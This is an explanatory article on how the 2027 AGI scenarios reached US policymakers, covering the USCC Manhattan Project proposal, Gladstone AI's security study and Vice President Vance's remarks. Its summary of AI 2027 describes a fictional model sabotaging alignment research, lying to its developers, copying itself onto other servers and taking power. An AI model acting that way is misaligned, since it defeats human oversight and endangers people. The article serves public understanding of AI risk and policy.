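# How the 2027 AGI scenarios reached governments, and what governments did with them

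## What do the two scenarios say, and what do their authors ask of governments?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and two texts that put it around 2027 found readers well outside the AI industry. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is a series of essays. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (3 April 2025), is a month-by-month story of the years ahead, and Vice President JD Vance read it. Officials, legislators and think tanks have argued over both texts. It is harder to establish what governments took from them, partly because each text combines forecasts of what governments will do with views on what they should do.

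Both texts use the same few terms. Superintelligence is AI better than the best humans at essentially every cognitive task, though in 2026 President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as a new name for AI of every kind. Frontier AI means the most capable models of the day, but each law sets its own threshold by computing power, revenue or both. Official documents also define AGI in different ways. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a system that acts against their intentions.

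### Aschenbrenner's count

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI systems much smarter than people in line with human intent. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his own account, reported in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. He launched an AGI investment fund alongside the 165-page series, so he had a financial stake in the subject.

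His argument begins with arithmetic. An order of magnitude, or OOM, is a factor of ten. Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power behind leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that more efficient algorithms add about another half. Half an order of magnitude is the square root of ten, roughly 3.2, so each of these multiplies by a little more than three every year. For the four years from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to 2027, the sum is:

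- computing power: 4 × 0.5 = 2 OOMs, a factor of 100
- algorithms: 4 × 0.5 = 2 OOMs, another factor of 100
- together: 2 + 2 = 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000

A leading model of 2027 would then have 10,000 times the "effective compute" of GPT-4. Training it would be like training GPT-4's design with 10,000 times as much computing power, even though the actual computing power would have grown only a hundredfold. Aschenbrenner also expects gains from "unhobbling", the changes that turn a chatbot into an agent that can work by itself, but he doesn't assign them a yearly rate in his calculation.

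Aschenbrenner links effective compute to ability by comparing models to children of different ages. He says models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expects another jump of that size by 2027 and calls AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". The multiplication is sound if the yearly rates hold. The link between effective compute and ability is much less certain, because the comparison with children is a loose impression of what the models could do, and nobody can tell what a model can do from a 10,000-fold increase alone. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, warned at the time that he relied on a good deal of speculation and projection.

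Aschenbrenner expects progress to continue past human level. Once AGI exists, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies to automate AI research, with AI systems designing and training new ones under little or no human supervision. At half an order of magnitude a year, algorithmic progress would total five orders of magnitude in ten years, and he thinks the copies could achieve that in a year or less. This rapid rise in AI ability, caused by AI speeding up its own development, is called an intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement.

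He expects Washington's security establishment to step in as the race tightens, with some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the reasoning. The American and Chinese governments will both recognise how near superintelligence is and pour resources into winning. The US government will then nationalise AGI research to stop the theft of secrets and to keep unconstrained private actors from becoming the most powerful players in the world. The digest adds that if nationalisation is coming, much of the current effort to regulate AI companies misses the point, an argument that bears on nearly every AI bill since.

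### The story in *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, heads the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit. He wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, a competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, a Harvard student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who made the prose livelier. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

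The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. A multiplier measures the speedup. At 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as its staff would make in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. In March 2027 it has a system that outperforms the best human coders. A vote in October divides the story into two endings, and in the darker one OpenBrain has superintelligence by December.

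China nationalises its AI research in mid-2026. In February 2027 its spies steal OpenBrain's Agent-2 weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. The President weighs nationalising OpenBrain, listens to advisers from the tech industry, and settles for stricter security terms in the company's defence contract. By August his staff are working on plans that were only hypothetical a year earlier. One would hand rival companies' data centres to OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act, which lets the President direct private industry for national defence. The Pentagon gets an order to prepare strikes on Chinese data centres. A much smaller group considers what to do if an AI goes rogue, and diplomats sketch an arms control treaty that few of their superiors want.

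In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that Agent-4, its newest model, is sabotaging alignment research. In the story, Agent-4 is doing so, and it intends to make its successor loyal to itself. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times* in October, Congress issues subpoenas, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company executives and officials. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and it is under pressure to decide quickly because DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain now makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so it would lose about four years of research at the old pace if the committee deliberated for a month.

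The story splits here. In the "race" ending, the committee votes six to four to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own ends, senior officials come to depend on Agent-5's advice, and the President rejects a Chinese offer to pause. The American and Chinese AIs later arrange a sham peace between the two countries, and in mid-2030 the successor the AIs designed together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

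In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes six to four the other way. Dozens of outside researchers join the company, catch Agent-4 in contradictory lies and persuade the leadership to shut it down. OpenBrain rebuilds with models that reason in readable English. The President uses the Defense Production Act to fold the other American AGI projects into OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The United States also orders location tracking for all chips. Humans stay in control, but only a very small group of them. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, consider this outcome bad too, because it concentrates power irreversibly.

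### Forecast and advice

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they aimed for predictive accuracy and that the scenario, including its slowdown ending, is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They wrote the slowdown branch by starting from the same October crisis as the other branch and asking what would most likely leave humans in control. They prefer slowing down to racing, but say they do not endorse many of the choices in either branch.

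So a policy can match the plot of *AI 2027* and still go against its authors' wishes. A president who merged the leading AI companies under the Defense Production Act would be doing something they forecast but advised against. Chip tracking also occurs in the plot, but members of the team later publicly supported it.

In November 2025 the authors added a note that 2027, the year in the title, had been their single most likely year for AGI at the time of publication. Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. A reader who took the title to mean that AGI would probably exist by the end of 2027 would overestimate the authors' confidence.

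Aschenbrenner does not separate prediction from advice in the same way. Two of his chapter titles, "Lock Down the Labs" and "The Free World Must Prevail", are instructions. He wants the companies to protect their models and research secrets from foreign spies, the United States to stay ahead of China, and the state to lead the final stage of development. He also predicts that the state will take this lead, which makes his influence hard to trace, because a government that moved in this direction might be following his advice or might have done so without it.

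### What the AI Futures Project went on to recommend

The first detailed proposals from Kokotajlo's circle came in a guest post on the project's blog. Nick Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, writes for himself, but he notes that most of the project's staff tentatively agree with him. He sorts the possible futures into four plans:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down and verify each other's compliance.
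- Plan B: the US government backs a race, builds a lead of a year or more, and then spends that lead on alignment research.
- Plan C: private companies race with little government involvement, and the leading ones are somewhat worried about alignment.
- Plan D: private companies race, and the leader is not worried.

Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the best and also the least likely. He therefore looks for measures that would make it easier to achieve but do no harm if it never happens, and he finds few that he fully trusts.

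One of Marsh's proposals is a joint select committee of Congress on AGI. It would run for about two years and bring together the best-informed members of both houses, with their own staff, the power to subpoena lab leaders, and access to confidential information. Marsh argues that the existing committees are large and overburdened, and that AGI cuts across all their remits. He would also use special hiring powers to bring AI experts into the executive branch, especially the White House and two Commerce Department offices: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls.

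Marsh's other firm proposals concern chips, and they address two suspicions that could cause a deal with China to collapse. Either side might suspect the other of hiding chips, so he proposes a registry of the location and owner of every AI chip above a certain power. Washington could use its existing powers to demand information from domestic industry, and its intelligence agencies could look for large data centres abroad, which run hot and are hard to conceal. Either side might also suspect the other of training forbidden models on chips it has disclosed. For this he wants public money for a retrofit kit that restricts a data centre to inference, meaning that it can run models from an approved list but cannot train new ones. Companies could then continue to serve paying customers during a pause. Without the kit, the only sure check would be to unplug the machines, and he expects the companies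 to lobby hard against that.

Marsh then discusses five popular policies he is unsure about, several of them close to what Aschenbrenner wants. Data centres secure enough to keep out a hostile state would protect models from theft, but they would also hide AI progress from outsiders and make a secret intelligence explosion more likely. A "Manhattan Project for AI" might calm the race among American companies, or it might concentrate power in a few hands and be run badly. Preparing to sabotage Chinese data centres could provoke a war. He is doubtful about export controls on chips and, to a lesser degree, on chipmaking equipment. Stronger controls slow China down, but they encourage smuggling and push China to build its own supply chain, and a United States that feels sure of winning has less reason to bargain. Opinions within AI Futures differ on this. The two camps therefore partly disagree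 about security and a state project, although critics and admirers often treat the "AGI 2027" view as a single position.

In July 2026, Larsen, Dean, Brendan Halstead, Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Kokotajlo published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It sets out a fuller programme than the first scenario and has the opposite purpose; the AI Futures Project's announcement calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise have arrived, to 2040. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend".

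He gave Rodriguez and Cox four principles for the deal. The first is to buy time by ruling out intelligence explosions. The second is total transparency about AI research, with companies publishing how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private. He told Axios, for *First look* (2026), that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights". The third is to spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up and no small group holds a monopoly. The fourth is to keep the arrangement reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the slowdown, so a race that restarted later would run faster than the one the deal had stopped. To prevent this, the parties would destroy the data centres built under the deal if it broke down.

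Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not a co-author this time, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few firms design them and a few factories make them. They trace existing chips through sales records and power use, which the team estimates would find 98.5% of them. They then move the chips into licensed data centres that each side may audit, and together raise a shared ceiling on AI ability. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it at roughly the level of top human experts and set those systems to work on alignment. Each country would regulate its own companies and verify what the others did, without a world regulator.

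The missing 1.5% of chips are also part of the reason the delay lasts about a decade. The team assumes that China would hide as many chips as it could and secretly train a military AI on them, and calculates that this project would take somewhat more than ten years to become decisive. A much longer slowdown would leave the honest party exposed. Alexander adds that arms control agreements tend to be short-lived, and that hardware and algorithms keep improving until a small, easily hidden cluster is enough to train something dangerous.

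The team does not expect governments to do all this. Its members put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5 to 20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it happens. He therefore gave a shorter list of near-term requests in the same interview: limits on how companies divide their computing power (for instance, 80% for serving customers and 20% for research), chip tracking, whistleblower protection, and more AI expertise inside government. He also asks officials to either enforce export controls or repeal them. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because, he says, Chinese progress largely depends on American progress.

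### The recommendations, and how to judge whether anyone took them up

The list below includes only requests specific enough to compare with policy. Aschenbrenner made requests 1 to 3, and Marsh made requests 4 to 8, though Kokotajlo repeats 5 and 6. Requests 9 to 12 come from Plan A, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors.

1. Secure the leading AI labs against espionage, so that foreign states cannot steal model weights or research secrets.
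2. Keep the United States ahead of China in AI.
3. Develop AGI in a project that the government leads.
4. Create a joint select committee on AGI in Congress.
5. Bring AI experts into the executive branch.
6. Set up a registry that records where advanced AI chips are and who owns them.
7. Develop equipment that limits data centres to running models, and prepare to install it.
8. Open talks with China on mutual transparency and on verifying large data centres.
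9. Require AI companies to disclose how they train models and what their research clusters do.
10. Protect whistleblowers at AI companies.
11. Cap the share of computing power that a company may spend on AI research.
12. Conclude a verified deal with China that delays superintelligence to about 2040.

No government could follow the whole list, because numbers 2 and 3 involve a state-led race that number 12 is meant to end. Export controls are not a separate item on the list. They could support a US lead, but the AI Futures team is split on them.

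The items also differ in how much a match would prove. American officials wanted to stay ahead of China long before June 2024, so a strategy document that repeats number 2 is almost no evidence of Aschenbrenner's influence. A bill to create a joint select committee on AGI would be much stronger evidence, because few other people were asking for one. But a sponsor might still have reached the idea independently, so the record of who read, met or quoted whom matters as much as the text of the policy. That record comes in three grades, from strongest to weakest. Even the strongest shows only that a text reached someone, not whether it changed what they did.

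- **Named reference:** an official or an official document cites the scenario or its author. Example: a senator quotes *AI 2027* at a hearing.
- **Documented contact:** a record shows that the authors briefed, advised or testified to the people who acted. Example: Kokotajlo briefs a legislator's staff, and the legislator later introduces a bill on whistleblowers.
- **Resemblance only:** a policy matches a recommendation, but no record links the two. Example: an agency starts a chip registry, and nothing shows that its staff had read Marsh or spoken to him.

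## How did "Situational Awareness" reach Washington?

Aschenbrenner wrote for people in power. Fortune compares his aim to that of George Kennan, the American diplomat whose "Long Telegram" warned Washington about the Soviet threat. In the introduction to "Situational Awareness", Aschenbrenner claims that only a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs, can see what is coming.

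Founders and investors passed the essay around in the summer of 2024, and Aschenbrenner promoted it in a four-hour interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Fortune reports that policymakers and national security officials circulated it too, and that by 2025 Aschenbrenner was talking privately with some policymakers. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who spent two years at OpenAI, told the magazine that he had expected "some general or national security person" to read it and demand action.

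Fortune doesn't name any of these officials or date the conversations. Its profile is decent evidence that the essay was circulating in government, but it doesn't link Aschenbrenner to any particular decision. A longtime AI governance expert also told Fortune that Aschenbrenner had taken what was already "common wisdom" inside the leading labs and packaged it well. Officials who never read the essay could therefore have heard much the same from people who worked at those labs.

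The essay's best-known admirer was Ivanka Trump, who praised it on X in September 2024, while her father was campaigning for a second term. She had advised him in the White House during his first term but held no office when she wrote the post, so it doesn't count as a named reference by an official. The post shows that the essay had reached Trump's family four months before he returned to office. Fortune mentions her praise but does not report that her father read the essay.

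Some of Aschenbrenner's former allies wish fewer people had read "Situational Awareness". Several AI safety researchers told Fortune that he had turned their arguments for caution into a sales pitch, and that talk of a race with China could start one. Aaronson worries that the essay reached Washington just as people who wanted to speed up AI were gaining power there, and that they will use it whether or not Aschenbrenner agrees with them. If Aaronson is right, officials may quote the essay to support things they already wanted to do, so even a reference to it by name would be weak evidence that it influenced them.

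### The commission's Manhattan Project

The first official proposal that resembled Aschenbrenner's came five months after his essay. On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent Congress its annual report. The first recommendation in the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

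Congress created the commission in October 2000. Its job is to monitor how trade with China affects American national security and to recommend laws and administrative action, according to the web page for its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024). It cannot make law itself. The leaders of both parties in Congress choose its 12 members. All 12 voted to approve the 2024 report, which contains 32 recommendations. They marked ten as the most important and put the AGI programme at the top.

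The commissioners define AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and add that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first phrase describes AGI in the usual sense, but the second describes superintelligence, so Congress could not have told from this wording when the race would be over.

One of the recommendation's two specific measures is broad multiyear contracting authority, with funding, for deals with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, but a company is more likely to build a huge data centre for the government if its contract lasts until the centre is in use.

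The other measure is a "DX" rating for AI supplies. The Defense Priorities and Allocations System lets the government give its orders priority when they are needed for national defence. DX is the highest rating, and a supplier must fill a DX order before its other orders. If the Pentagon ordered Nvidia chips under this rating, Nvidia's commercial customers would have to wait, and so would other buyers of the electrical transformers that a data centre needs. The government could not use the rating to seize a company's property. But the commissioners asked for it to apply to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", a phrase that could cover much of the technology industry.

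Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, said in an interview that Axios (2025) published in February that the programme would have to run on contracts with AI companies, just as the Apollo programme and the original Manhattan Project had relied on contracts with industry. He said the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". Contracts would leave the companies in private hands, whereas Aschenbrenner expects the state to lead the final stage of development.

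### Did the idea come from the essay?

"Situational Awareness" came out early enough that it could have influenced the commission's report. The report is current to 11 October 2024, four months after the essay came out and a couple of weeks after Ivanka Trump's post.

The obvious place to look for a citation is the chapter containing the recommendation, the commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). It draws on the commission's hearing *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), held on 1 February 2024. No witness there could have cited the essay, which came out four months later. The AI testimony from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) dealt with Chinese investment and the institutions behind China's commercial AI. The commissioners also consulted experts outside the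 hearing, one of whom could have brought up the essay.

Neither the recommendation nor the chapter's comparison of American and Chinese AI names Aschenbrenner. The chapter uses the phrase "situational awareness", but in its older military sense, in a passage about how AI could help Chinese commanders in battle. Unless one of the chapter's more than 600 endnotes cites Aschenbrenner's essay, the only evidence of a link is resemblance, and even a citation would show only that someone on the staff had read the essay.

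Kuiken's account of the proposal's origin doesn't mention Aschenbrenner either. He told Axios that he had put the idea to his fellow commissioners himself, arguing that they should assume China's progress could surprise them at any time and not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them that China had pulled ahead.

The content of the recommendation also suggests that the commission did not borrow closely from the essay. Aschenbrenner's most distinctive demand is that the labs protect their models and secrets from foreign spies. He had already made this demand at OpenAI, in a memo that called the company's security "egregiously insufficient". He says the memo was the real reason OpenAI fired him, which the company denies. The commission's AGI recommendation doesn't mention lab security or give a date for AGI, the part of the essay most readers remember. Someone working from Aschenbrenner's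 text would probably have kept at least one of these.

The commissioners could have come across the idea elsewhere. Jacob Helberg, who co-chaired the February hearing, was an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, and people in Silicon Valley had been talking about a Manhattan Project for AI for years. The essay may well have made it easier to propose one in public, but the record is inconclusive.

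### A proposal without a case

The commissioners offered remarkably little argument for a proposal of this size. Their chapter compares the United States and China in some detail, and much of the comparison favours the United States, which was ahead in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power. The chapter cites one estimate that Chinese firms were around five years behind in mass-producing leading-edge logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman thought China's AI developers were at least two years behind. The commissioners also describe China's 2017 plan to become a leader in AI by 2030 and its military's interest in drones, reconnaissance and target recognition. This explains why they would worry about losing the lead, but not why AGI should be the goal or why the government needs a special programme to reach it.

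Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, made this objection within days. He thought the recommendation read like an insertion because he could not find the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" anywhere else in the nearly 800-page report. He tentatively concluded that some of the commissioners or staff had included it to test public reaction. He also thought the wording did not match the rest of the report, but his example was the phrase "usurp the sharpest human minds", and the commission's published text has "surpass". The missing argument is much better evidence of an insertion than the style. Kuiken's later account, in which one commissioner brings the idea to the others, fits Ball's guess fairly well.

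Ball then listed questions the commissioners should have asked, some of them about the comparison with the bomb. The military uses in the chapter, such as autonomous drones, probably don't depend on large general-purpose models. AGI might be more like electricity or the computer, which armies need everywhere but nobody would think of as a weapon, and he doubted that a Manhattan Project for electricity would have made sense. He also questioned whether the United States would win a race run by governments. He quoted the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought that China already had the electricity for a gigawatt data centre, could build one in about six months and could gather its chips there, but had not yet tried.

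His other questions were practical. He asked whether the leading companies would have to merge, who would choose between their different technical approaches, whether their many foreign employees could stay, and whether the military would release AGI to the public or keep it. The government was also pursuing antitrust cases against several of the firms it would be asking to work together. Some of these problems might be solvable, but the commissioners had not raised them.

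The journalist Garrison Lovely disputed the commission's premise in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. Helberg had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI", but Lovely found no evidence for this in the commission's report. Its few mentions of AGI were all in the passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Lovely also noted that the chapter refers to a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". These errors don't make the recommendation wrong, but they suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the chapter. Lovely's more important point is that a country can want to lead the world in AI without trying to build AGI, and the commissioners gave Congress no reason to think that China was trying to build it.

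Kuiken and Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, defended the proposal in the Axios interview, though they were not answering Ball or Lovely directly. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Schriver said he did not think the administration was completely opposed to regulation, and that he would be more concerned if the United States grew complacent while China surged ahead.

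By then they had a new argument, because in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a model that many people compared to Sputnik. Schriver called the timing helpful because the administration was considering tighter export controls. R1 supports Kuiken's warning about surprises, but a strong model from a private company is not evidence of a state programme to build AGI. DeepSeek also made R1 with limited funding, which offers little support for the claim that the United States needs a vast public programme to stay ahead. The commissioners never addressed Ball's practical questions, and other strategists later opposed the project itself, partly because it might provoke China.

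### Gladstone AI's plan for a secure project

Some of the missing detail came from Gladstone AI, a company that works on AI and national security. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) spent a year studying how a government-backed project could succeed or fail. They interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators, lab researchers, data centre builders and constitutional lawyers.

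Harris and Harris credit Aschenbrenner with spreading the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, but not with inventing it. They write that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years before it "hit the mainstream" with his "influential manifesto". In the same passage, they link to Ivanka Trump's post and cite the USCC recommendation as a formal call for the government to get involved. They are well placed to judge because they had been working on the subject since 2020 and had made their own recommendations to the government in March 2024. But they don't claim that the commissioners got the idea from the essay, and their study comes from Gladstone, a private company, so it is not an official reference.

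The study documents another route into Congress. Harris and Harris spoke to dozens of congressional offices to find out what politicians would accept. They don't name the offices, so readers can't match these conversations to later bills.

On substance, they are closer to Aschenbrenner than to the commission, because they put security before speed. "Until we've secured the labs, there is no lead for us to lose", they write. National security professionals described to them how a race might go wrong. An American lab gets close to superintelligence, and Chinese spies notice, steal what they need to reproduce the work, and then sabotage the lab in ways that are hard to trace, while Chinese companies complete the work. If this is realistic, the commission's contracts and priority orders could speed up China's progress too.

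How realistic it is depends on how badly spies have penetrated the labs. Harris and Harris think China has almost certainly got into all the leading ones. They cite public cases, including a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and a hacking group that targeted OpenAI's staff with deceptive emails. They also cite anonymous testimony, including a researcher's account of a running joke that his lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because of all the spying. The public cases prove that China is trying and sometimes succeeds. The claim about every lab depends much more on interviews that outsiders can't check, and Harris and Harris have blacked out parts of the study.

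Harris and Harris expect the repairs to be slow. American data centres use Chinese-made components that could hide tools for spying or sabotage, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Moving this production to the United States would take years. Staffing is just as difficult, because a large share of the researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, and Beijing is known to pressure people through their families. They therefore want work to start very soon on a new data centre with security built in from the start. They also want the project tied to operations that disrupt rival projects abroad. Both ideas resemble policies that Marsh is unsure about.

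One former OpenAI researcher disagreed with the authors' view that lab executives underestimate the threat. He suspected that the executives fully understood it and didn't care. Better security would slow them down, and he guessed that they expected only a light penalty from the government if spies got in. If he is right, briefing the companies will achieve very little, and only rules with heavy penalties would change their behavior.

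Harris and Harris also take up two problems that the commission's recommendation leaves out. The first is that superintelligence might be impossible to control, which they say should weigh heavily in national strategy. The second is that it would give enormous power to whoever commanded it. They propose something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. They also want a way of eventually passing the benefits to ordinary Americans. But they want all this done quickly, because they think China building superintelligence first would be far worse than the cost and disruption of the project.

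### What Congress did with the recommendation

A USCC recommendation has no legal force. Congress would have to pass a bill to create the AGI programme the commissioners described, and then fund it, but the Secretary of Defense can assign a DX rating without a new law.

In February 2025, the commissioners were still taking their report to lawmakers and officials. Congress was busy with budget reconciliation, the procedure for passing tax and spending bills by simple majority, and Axios expected work on specific legislation to pick up later.

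The commission had moved on to other subjects. Its *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025) lists hearings on subjects including Chinese manufacturing, China's ties with Russia, Iran and North Korea, Southeast Asia, space, and energy. The list doesn't show whether the commissioners renewed, changed or dropped their AGI recommendation that year. The federal government did start a large AI programme in November 2025, the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, but President Trump created it by executive order.

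## How did AI 2027 reach Vice President Vance, and what did he make of it?

*AI 2027* has at least one publicly known reader in government, Vice President JD Vance, who brought it up himself in a *New York Times* interview in May 2025. Most of the officials who read Aschenbrenner's essay are anonymous.

### The podcast and the interview

About a million people visited the scenario's web page in the few weeks after it came out in April 2025, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for an earlier episode of the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *Times* who hosts its podcast *Interesting Times*, was an early reader. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) told Kokotajlo that he read it quickly, had about two hours of dark thoughts, and then went back to tariffs and the question of who the new pope would be.

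The *Times* published Kokotajlo's conversation with Douthat on 15 May. Kokotajlo went through the plot and said his own best guess had already moved from 2027 to 2028. He expected AI to automate programming first and many other jobs soon afterwards, including plumbing and electrical work once superintelligent systems had designed the robots. Douthat thought this was too fast, because robot factories need land and supply chains. He would have bet that mass production of a good robot plumber would come five to ten years after its design. Kokotajlo expected it to take much less time, partly because governments afraid of China would set up special economic zones with no red tape.

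He also explained why those governments would be afraid. He said that if the United States kept its superintelligent systems locked away while China put its own to work in factories and the army, China would dominate completely after a year or so. It would have drones that could defeat the American air force and perhaps weapons that could shoot down American nuclear missiles.

Six days later the *Times* published Douthat's interview with Vance, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025). They had met at the American embassy in Rome the day after the inaugural mass of Pope Leo XIV and talked for about an hour, mostly about religion, immigration and trade. Near the end, Douthat turned to AI and mentioned that his last guest had been prophesying doom. Vance had not listened to the podcast, but he volunteered, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you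 had on."

Vance almost certainly meant AI 2027, so his remark counts as a named reference by a serving official, even though he named neither the scenario nor its author. The remark was very brief, and he didn't say when he read the paper, who gave it to him or what he thought of any particular part. The podcast may have led him to it, or he may have read it weeks earlier on the advice of his staff or of friends in Silicon Valley. Either way, the podcast gave him an occasion to mention it. He didn't listen to the episode, so he missed Kokotajlo's update unless he heard about it elsewhere.

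Vance's remark is evidence that the text of *AI 2027* reached him, but not that he had contact with Kokotajlo or his co-authors, and he did not mention a briefing from them. About 25 tabletop exercises helped the team write the scenario, but without a record of who took part, they can't be counted as briefings for officials.

### What worried him

Douthat asked Vance about harms short of the apocalypse, and Vance answered with a list of them. He then said he was worried about "this stuff" and mentioned the paper. The *80,000 Hours* team later used those last two remarks in a video about the scenario, as an example of politicians in Washington paying attention. The clip leaves out the earlier exchange, which shows that "this stuff" meant the harms he had listed.

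Vance first talked about loneliness. He said young people were dating less, and he partly blamed technology. He feared that millions of teenagers would grow attached to chatbots designed to hold their attention, and would then find real people less satisfying because people have needs of their own. He also warned that cybersecurity could soon be gone, with bank accounts no longer safe and communications in space disrupted by AI.

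So Vance accepted that AI might soon do serious damage. His fear of cyberattacks overlaps with *AI 2027*, in which OpenBrain's safety team worries that Agent-2 could hack into other servers and copy itself there, but many people feared AI-assisted hacking before the scenario was published in April 2025. His remarks about chatbots and dating have little to do with the plot, and he did not say that he expected AI systems to deceive their developers or seize power, which is the scenario's main subject.

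Vance disagreed with *AI 2027* about jobs. In the scenario, companies are laying off entire departments by July 2027. Vance said that new technology usually makes workers more productive and seldom replaces them. People in the 1970s had predicted that cash machines would end the job of bank teller, he said, yet there were now more tellers than when the machines arrived, doing somewhat different work. He suggested that truck drivers might get more sleep and better pay, and spend their time on the last mile of delivery. When Douthat remarked that this implied rather slow change by the standards of current predictions, Vance agreed.

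Vance's argument has two weaknesses. In Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Matthew Yglesias pointed out that the number of bank tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He thought this mostly showed how hard it is to predict when a technology will take jobs. He also saw no technical obstacle to automating the last mile, since several American cities already have driverless taxis, and noted that the main saving from a self-driving truck is the driver's wages. Kokotajlo had raised the other weakness on the podcast. Workers displaced by earlier machines could move to new jobs, but AGI would by definition be able to do the new jobs too. Vance's examples support his argument only if AGI is not coming soon, which he did not claim.

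Yglesias still gave him credit for engaging with the subject, which he thought Trump and most Democrats were not doing.

### Could the United States pause?

Douthat's last question on AI was whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and said the arms race might make pausing difficult.

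Vance said he didn't know, because if the United States paused and China didn't, Americans might end up enslaved to AI that China controlled. The Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* faces almost the same problem.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, took this as good news. In *AI #117*, published the same week, he said it was fair enough that Vance would not want to pause alone, and read the answer as an opening bid from someone who might agree to a pause if one were necessary and China joined in. This reading is plausible, because Washington had treated new technologies as a contest with China for years, and Vance could easily have dismissed the idea if he thought it absurd. A treaty might also meet his objection, since the United States would not be pausing alone if each side could check that the other had stopped.

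The pessimistic reading is that Vance had already ruled out a pause because of the race with China. He described only two outcomes, a pause or Chinese domination, and practically any American politician given that choice will refuse the pause. He didn't ask whether China might agree to stop, or how anyone would check. A reader could even have learned this way of thinking from *AI 2027*, which vividly describes what falling behind would mean.

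Both readings go further than what Vance said. He never said that he would support a pause if China took part, so Mowshowitz had to infer that bargain, but Vance didn't reject a pause either. Douthat had asked whether the government *could* pause, so we can infer little from Vance's "I don't know" about whether he thought it should, and his later statements are better evidence.

He then changed the subject to the Pope. He said the American government was not equipped to provide full moral leadership through the changes AI would bring, but the Church was built for that work, and he hoped Leo would take it on. This idea fits his worries about loneliness and family life. It does much less for the problem he had just raised, because moral leadership from the Church would not help the American government find out whether China had stopped training its models.

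### What he said afterwards

Vance had firm views on AI before AI 2027 was published. In February 2025, at the AI summit in Paris, he warned that "excessive regulation" could hold the technology back. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and that the United States would never restrict its citizens' free speech, as Fortune (2025) reported. The United States did not sign a declaration there in favour of safe and trustworthy AI, though scores of countries did, including China.

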